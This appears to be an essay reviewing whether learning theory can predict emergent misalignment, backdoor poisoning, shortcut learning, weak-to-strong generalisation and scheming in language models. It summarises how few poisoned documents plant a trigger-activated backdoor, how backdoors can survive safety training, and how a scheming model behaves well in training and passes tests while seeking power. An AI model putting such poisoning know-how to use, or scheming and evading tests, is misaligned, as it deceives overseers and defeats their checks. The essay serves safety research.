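A model trained to give bad advice in one domain could learn a narrow rule ("give bad financial advice") or a general one ("give bad advice"). Soligo and others measured the efficiency and stability of the two solutions and found the general one much easier to reach. This seems to conflict with the insecure-code results, in which models first learned the task and only later misbehaved elsewhere.

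The difference may come from the data. Medical advice produced broad misalignment early, as one would expect if the general solution is easier, while insecure code is further from most questions about harm. Also, the solution that is more stable at the end of training need not be the one training reaches first. The description-length account gives another reason training might favor the general rule, since a rule that isn't restricted to one domain may take fewer bits to describe.

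In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. They were looking for a narrow solution, meaning a model that fitted the financial data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no clear case, and small differences between runs shrank as they tested the models on more answers.

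Across most of their models and datasets, misalignment increased steadily as the training loss fell. This is consistent with the safe checkpoints in the insecure-code experiments, because a model's score on a task can stop improving while its training loss keeps falling, and the misalignment may come from that later part of training.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether subliminal learning could explain emergent misalignment, since AI models write many of the harmful datasets used to study it. They built two datasets from human answers to chemistry questions, one from the most upvoted answers and one from the most downvoted. Training on either dataset produced broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers produced more. Emergent misalignment therefore does not require traits hidden in AI-written text. The result for the upvoted answers shows why experiments need a control trained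 on harmless data.

### Did theory predict these results?

Linear networks learn stronger modes first, which can reproduce the insecure-code result. Suppose the coding task is a mode of strength 2 and broad misalignment a mode of strength 0.5, and both start at 0.001 in a two-layer linear network. When the network has learned 93 per cent of the task, it has learned only 2.5 per cent of the misalignment. But if the two strengths are swapped, the network learns misalignment first, as may have happened with the medical data. Without a way to measure the strengths beforehand, the theory can fit either outcome.

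The timing constrains the linear approximation. In the lazy regime, each pattern approaches its target exponentially. If the task's rate is four times that of the misalignment, the model has learned 49 per cent of the misalignment by the time it has learned 93 per cent of the task. For the misalignment to be below 5 per cent at that point, the task's rate would have to be about fifty times higher. Either the rates are that far apart, or fine-tuning on insecure code is not close to linear, or the sentence test misses moderate changes. The published experiments can't distinguish these explanations.

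Zhang and colleagues came closer to a forecast. They used a model's internal activity on each test question, recorded before fine-tuning, to predict how harmful its answers would be afterwards. Their predictions explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in harmfulness between questions. When a question's activity overlapped more with that of the training prompts, fine-tuning also tended to shift the two in more similar directions. This is expected under a kernel theory, in which training on one input affects another to the extent that the two share sensitivities. But they fitted their predictor to scores from models that were already misaligned, so it relies on a statistical regularity rather than a calculation from the equations of training.

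The record for subliminal learning is better but uneven. Cloud and others published their theorem together with the experiments it explains, and it doesn't let us predict which traits will transfer or how strongly. Chen and colleagues' theory makes quantitative predictions about the path of training in a language model, which is possible because training changes only one short vector and the researchers know the teacher's vector in advance.

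## Which safety predictions theory could deliver soon

Most theoretical work on subliminal learning and emergent misalignment has explained results researchers already had. A forecast made before training would be more useful for safety, because developers could still change the data or the method. Theory is much closer to providing such forecasts for some behaviours than for others.

### What safety researchers want from theory

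The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has published a list of problems for theorists. Its *Learning Theory* agenda includes forecasting when a model is likely to develop a tendency to scheme and which learning-rate schedules would lead to harmful behaviour, so that developers can intervene before harm occurs. AISI also wants an upper limit on how fast a model forgets its safety training during later fine-tuning. It complains that most explanations of known failures were devised afterwards and could not have predicted them.

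In its *TAIS RFP* (2025), the funder Open Philanthropy invited proposals on similar questions, including on *inductive biases*, the tendencies that lead training to one solution rather than another when both fit the data. Applicants had to check their claims on real networks and avoid relying on assumptions that fail in realistic settings. Open Philanthropy believed that experiments were usually the better way to learn about current models. It wanted theory for questions that experiments can't settle, such as those that would require trying every possible input.

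*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) explains why testing a model may not be enough. Two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently in new situations. Most alignment methods work by changing the training data, for example by adding example answers or human preferences. The paper argues that developers therefore need to know how data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure determines what the network does in new situations.

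### Which of two cues a model relies on

An answer that pleases human raters is usually also helpful, so training on ratings could teach a model to help or merely to please. The training data barely distinguish these two goals, and the difference matters only when the pleasing answer isn't the helpful one.

Linear theory gives a simple answer for two cues that predict the training labels perfectly. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the input be (ay, by), where a and b are the sizes of the cues. A linear network that starts from very small weights ends up with weights proportional to (a, b). When the cues conflict, the input is (a, −b) and the output is

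(a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

With a = 2 and b = 1 the output is 0.6, so the network follows the larger cue.

If the cues conflict in some training examples, there is a single best linear solution, and a fully trained linear network reaches it whatever the sizes of the cues. Nonlinear networks are less reliable. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a cue predicts the label from how "available" it is, meaning how easily the network can extract it. The theory implies that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units is unavoidably biased towards available cues. This bias, which a linear model would not show, can outweigh a difference in predictive value.

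The neural tangent kernel provides one way to measure availability, because a lazy network learns the kernel's strongest patterns first. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) applies this idea to image classifiers. In one test, a classifier had to tell water birds from land birds in photographs where other features partly predicted the answer. It learned one shortcut faster than the correct label and another more slowly. The availability measure can miss a shortcut that the network learns after the others.

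The best evidence from language models concerns the order in which they use cues. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) examines checkpoints of four OLMo-2 models on a task that requires comparing two entities. All four relied first on how frequent the entities were, then on their position in the prompt. The 13-billion-parameter model learned to make the comparison correctly after about 1 trillion training tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never did. Extrapolating from the 7-billion-parameter model would therefore have correctly predicted the order of the larger models' shortcuts, but not their final behaviour.

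Researchers lack a way to measure the size of each cue inside a language model before training. Fine-tuning is the easiest place to try, because they can compute the kernel from the pretrained weights. Without any new mathematics, they could pick many pairs of equally predictive cues, record which cue the kernel favours, fine-tune the model, and then test it on examples where the cues conflict. They would need to use the same optimiser as developers, since Muon and gradient descent can favour different cues.

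### How rare a behaviour's examples can be

In the solvable skill model, the time a network takes to learn a skill is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. The number of relevant examples the network trains on in that time is the frequency multiplied by the time, so it is roughly the same at any frequency. Adding unrelated data dilutes the relevant examples but doesn't change how many the network needs.

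Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found this pattern in language models, though they were not testing the theory. They studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger phrase activates. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter, and added documents to the training data in which the trigger preceded gibberish. At every size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's.

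Halving or doubling the clean data for the two smaller models made little difference. Souly and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1 to 5 per cent while continuing to pretrain a Pythia model, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered most. The skill model explains why the amount of clean data has so little effect, but not why the required number of poisoned examples is nearly the same for models of different sizes.

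Other experiments seem to contradict this result. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the data, a 70-million-parameter model remembered almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Once the share passed 30 per cent, the model's recall began to improve steadily.

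Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. If the loss on web text falls with model size M as A·M^(−α), where A and α are constants, one more unit of capacity spent on web text lowers that loss by αA·M^(−α−1). Storing one bit of a fact that appears with frequency f lowers the loss by about f. An ideal learner therefore stores the fact only if f is above a threshold proportional to

M^(−(α+1))

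The loss on web text gives an estimate of 0.283 for α, so the predicted exponent is 1.283. The exponent measured from the biographies was 1.152. Under the predicted exponent, a model ten times larger should learn facts that are 19 times rarer, compared with about 14 times rarer under the measured one.

The theory also led to a surprising intervention, which is to remove some of the biographies when a model has too little capacity to learn them all at their current frequency. This makes the remaining biographies more frequent. In one experiment by Gu and colleagues on a 410-million-parameter model, keeping 56 per cent of the biographies raised accuracy from near zero to 40 per cent, but keeping 62.5 per cent left it near zero.

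The capacity theory and the backdoor results conflict less across model sizes than they seem to. If training data grows in proportion to model size M, the threshold number of examples changes only as M^(−α). It falls by a factor of about 2.4 between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues tested only 100, 250 and 500 documents, so they could have missed a change of this size.

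At a fixed model size, however, the capacity theory predicts that doubling the clean data doubles the number of examples a model needs, whereas the backdoor experiments found little effect. A likely reason is that a backdoor is one simple rule and takes up little capacity, while hundreds of thousands of biographies compete with web text for capacity. If so, a model would need a roughly fixed number of examples to learn a harmful behaviour that follows a simple rule, but a roughly fixed share of the data to learn a large body of harmful knowledge. Researchers could test this by adding behaviours of increasing complexity to the same corpus.

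The threshold also depends on what the model already knows. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model late in training needed only 1 to 2 per cent of the tokens it would have needed from initialisation to reach the same level of knowledge. The reduction was much smaller for facts that didn't fit what it already knew. From the final checkpoint, the model needed 12 times as many tokens to learn a shuffled assignment of capitals to countries as to learn the true one, compared with 1.3 times as many from initialisation. This resembles the theory of leaps, in which terms a network has already learned make later ones easier to learn.

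Models can learn a missing subject quickly, which is a problem for safety methods that filter dangerous subjects out of the training data. Researchers trained 12 smaller models without documents on astronomy, Chinese or the programming language Rust, and then added the missing subject. Eleven models closed half the gap in accuracy with 2 to 8 per cent of the tokens on that subject that they would have needed if it had been included from the start. But skills may return more slowly than vocabulary. A 7-billion-parameter model that had seen few Rust documents made up half its deficit in predicting Rust terms, but only 18 per cent of its Rust programs compiled, compared with 45 per cent for the unfiltered model.

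In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) calculate how a model's performance on clean text worsens as the poisoned share ε of its training data grows, but their theory doesn't predict whether the model learns a particular backdoor. In their language models, the damage followed a power law with a non-integer exponent, not the ε² expected near the best clean solution if the loss depends smoothly on ε. They reproduce such exponents in a regression model whose data contain rare, extreme values. For one setting of those data, the damage grows as ε^0.5 if the numbers of dimensions and samples go to infinity together, and as ε if data become plentiful first, so taking the wrong limit would give the wrong exponent.

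To forecast natural behaviours, researchers would have to count examples of them in the training data, which is difficult because the same task appears in many different wordings. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) avoids this problem by adding artificial tasks at known frequencies to the training data of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The larger models learned rare tasks that the smaller ones did not. Companies could use the same method to measure thresholds in a series of increasingly large models and extrapolate. They would have to extrapolate far, since Kimi K3 has about 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the backdoor experiments.

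### When a strong student corrects a weak supervisor

People may soon have to train models on tasks that they can't judge reliably. In 2023, Burns and others at OpenAI imitated this situation by fine-tuning strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models usually became more accurate than the weaker ones, an effect called *weak-to-strong generalisation*. The effect was much smaller when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

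The linear approximation shows how a student can improve on its teacher. Suppose the truth lies along a direction that the student learns at rate 1, and the teacher's mistakes are scattered over directions that it learns at rate 0.01. If the truth has strength 1 and the teacher's squared error is 0.1, the student's squared error changes as follows:

| Training time | Share of the truth learned | Share of the mistakes learned | Student's squared error |
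|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.135 |
| 5 | 99% | 5% | 0.0003 |
| 50 | 100% | 39% | 0.015 |
| 500 | 100% | 99% | 0.099 |

At time 5 the student is far better than its teacher, but by time 500 it has copied nearly all the teacher's mistakes. If the mistakes lay along the same easily learned direction as the truth, the student would copy them just as fast, and no stopping time would help. So a supervisor who makes scattered mistakes is much less of a problem than one who consistently prefers flattering answers.

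Several papers make this more precise. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) study networks whose hidden weights stay random while training changes only the output weights. In this setup, a wider network is a stronger one. For a simple class of targets, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to a quarter. This matches a limit that Medvedev and others had proved. With other targets or stopping times, the improvement can be smaller or disappear. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a linear version in which teacher and student have independent random features.

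The student in these models starts untrained, whereas a real strong model has been pretrained. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes three mechanisms, one of which includes pretraining. In that one, the student learns the task's easy features from its teacher and relies on pretraining for the hard features, which the teacher can't capture. In the other two, the student does better than the teacher either because its penalty on large weights compensates for a teacher penalty that is too weak, or because its penalty suits the target better than the teacher's does.

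For language models, researchers still need to measure how much of the supervisor's error lies along directions that the student learns easily. They can estimate this on questions with known answers by comparing the kernel's response to correct labels with its response to the supervisor's errors. They could then predict the best stopping point and the student's final accuracy before fine-tuning. But they would have to assume that the supervisor makes the same kinds of mistakes on questions that nobody can check, where the prediction would matter most.

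### Why scheming is the hardest to predict

A scheming model behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith's *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming* breaks this behavior into three components. The model must understand its situation, including that it is in training. It must have goals that extend beyond the current *episode*, the stretch of activity over which training rewards it. And it must seek reward as a means to power. The solvable models in the three families have nothing corresponding to these components, because they map an input to an output without representing their own training or later consequences.

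Reinforcement learning is a further obstacle. Theorists normally fix the data distribution in advance, but a model trained by reinforcement learning influences its own data through its actions. A single choice between two actions is still easy to solve. If the model takes the better-rewarded action with probability p, and one adjustable number controls p, then under gradient flow p grows at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². With the constant of proportionality set to 1, an action that starts at a probability of 0.001 takes about 1,000 units of time to become common, and one that starts at 0.0001 takes about 10,000. No one has an equivalent solution for the training of a frontier model, where thousands of choices follow one another and each can change the situations in which later ones arise.

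The nearest thing to a calculation about misaligned goals comes from Bayesian statistics. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare a simple, misaligned solution with a complex, aligned one that has a slightly lower loss. More examples favour the more accurate solution, the same trade-off that Carroll and colleagues applied to fading in-context learning. If the difference in complexity is 50 and the difference in loss is 0.001, the aligned solution takes over only after about 670,000 examples. The difference in loss comes only from training cases where the two solutions behave differently. If those cases were ten times rarer, the switch would come at about 7.9 million examples. Training could therefore produce misaligned behaviour even if the data specified the right behaviour perfectly.

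But this doesn't tell us whether a schemer is the simpler solution. Researchers have argued for both answers, and Open Philanthropy says the discussion has lacked a strong theoretical basis. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) describes the Bayesian theory as an idealisation that differs from real training, and proposes testing its predictions on real models.

Theory may help with the components of scheming sooner than with the whole. Carlsmith suggests taking models that don't know they are in training, rewarding them over episodes of different lengths, and measuring how far ahead their goals extend. This is another problem of two cues, because actions that are useful within an episode are often useful afterwards too.

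A second component is whether a hidden goal can survive further training. Researchers have studied this with backdoored models, some of which kept their bad behaviour through safety training. Under the linear approximation, safety training will hardly weaken the backdoor if the kernel between the safety-training prompts and the trigger prompt is close to zero. Computing this kernel could provide the estimate of forgetting that AISI wants, but only for a trigger researchers already know.

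Even a good forecast of scheming would be hard to confirm. Researchers can check a prediction about backdoors by entering the trigger and reading the output, but a scheming model would try to pass any test. Carlsmith therefore considers evidence from a model's internals important, along with tests that the model can't distinguish from real opportunities to misbehave.

### Average behaviour and rare failures

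The forecasts discussed so far concern typical outcomes, such as a model's accuracy or the time at which it learns a skill. Simon and colleagues prioritize accurate average-case predictions over strict worst-case bounds. But safety often depends on rare cases. A model that takes a dangerous action once in a million uses will do so about 100 times a day if people use it 100 million times a day. AISI makes the same point about training methods whose guarantees limit only the average error, since a single mistake may be enough to cause large-scale harm.

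Testing alone can't easily show that a model fails very rarely. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure rate is below one in a million, developers would need about 3 million independent tests without a failure. The test inputs would also have to resemble those the model receives in use, and the model would have to behave the same way in testing as in use.

Open Philanthropy's call includes a more direct approach, based on work by Wu and Hilton, which estimates the probability of behaviours too rare to find by sampling. One method models the distribution of the network's internal activity and extrapolates to its extremes. The Gaussian approximations behind many solvable models are risky here because they can underestimate those extremes. Suppose a model misbehaves when some internal score, with mean 0 and variance 1, exceeds 5. If the score is Gaussian, this happens about once in 3.5 million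 cases. If it follows a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, which has heavier tails, this happens about once in 2,400. Gaussian universality can therefore give the right average error but be wrong about the rate of rare failures by a factor of more than a thousand.

Average-case theory could still reduce risk by helping developers choose between training recipes or decide at which checkpoints to look for a new behaviour. It can't rule out dangerous exceptions in the resulting model.

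### Is the mathematics needed?

Simon and colleagues call the theory they hope for "learning mechanics", and they want it to provide "rigorous foundations for AI safety work". They argue that governments will struggle to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. They also expect the theory to help researchers who study the internals of trained networks, by explaining how the structures found there develop. They concede that a theory of whole language models will take a long time, but point out that "local theories" of small parts of the system have already led to rules for scaling learning rates, new optimisers, and methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data.

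Sceptics within AI safety think this is too little to show for the mathematics involved. They object that most of the theory explains results that were already known, and that engineers could have found the learning-rate rules by experiment or derived them from a much simpler toy model. Their favourite counterexample is a set of small models of *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. These models required little mathematics but led to sparse autoencoders, which at least one leading AI company uses to find features. Sceptics also point out that learning mechanics doesn't try to identify the algorithm inside any particular network, which an audit for hidden goals would require.

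Simon and colleagues answer this last objection by comparing learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its behaviour to psychology. They think all three are necessary. Others defend the theory by comparing it to quantum mechanics, which might have seemed useless for predicting the sun's future in the early twentieth century but turned out to be necessary for it. The sceptics reply that by the 1930s physicists already knew what the sun is made of and roughly where its energy comes from, whereas deep learning theory has no comparable account of how training produces capable systems.

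Researchers also disagree about what the theory's limited success implies. Some conclude that the important complexity must be in the data, so theorists should study data instead of training. No learner can generalise from arbitrary data, but that doesn't settle the question, because how a network generalises depends on its own biases as well as on the data.

The candidate predictions above support the sceptics' case against elaborate proofs more than their case against toy models. The capacity threshold and the constant number of examples each follow from a few lines of algebra, which suggests the sceptics are right that little mathematics is needed. But the other side also has some support, because both derivations are about solvable models, the superposition models are simplified systems too, and the capacity theory came close to a measured exponent.

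### Theory's timetable and AI's

Simon and colleagues list ten open problems, including solvable models of deep nonlinear learning and the prediction of scaling exponents, and expect theorists to be able to solve them in the next decade. AI may change so quickly that this is too late to guide the most important decisions. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, finds that their time horizon doubles within months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Even a doubling time of six months would make the tasks 16 times longer in two years, though the trend may not last.

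Hoogland argues for deeper theory by drawing a parallel with steam engines. After a boiler explosion killed ten people at Norwich in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Thermodynamics came decades later, so the example also shows that practical precautions can come before theory.

AI could speed up work on the theory. Systems that can prove hard theorems might solve models that theorists have not yet been able to solve, such as the joint training of several attention layers. Simon and colleagues doubt that AI working alone will suddenly complete the theory of deep learning. They expect people to work with AI, and they argue that people will need a theory they can understand to oversee AI systems.

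If toy models become easy to solve, the harder task will be choosing which ones are worth solving. For cues, rare behaviours and weak supervision, researchers already have usable equations but lack measurements on language models. AI agents can also help make these measurements, since they are good at writing and running experiments. But the experiments need computing power and saved checkpoints, which the companies training frontier models control.

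Predicting scheming requires a different kind of progress, because nobody knows which simplified model would capture it. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a frontier model. If researchers let an AI system they have reason to distrust choose the assumptions, they could end up with a correct proof that the wrong model is safe. They would still have to test the assumptions themselves, by measuring the real network and changing its training to see whether the predicted effect appears.
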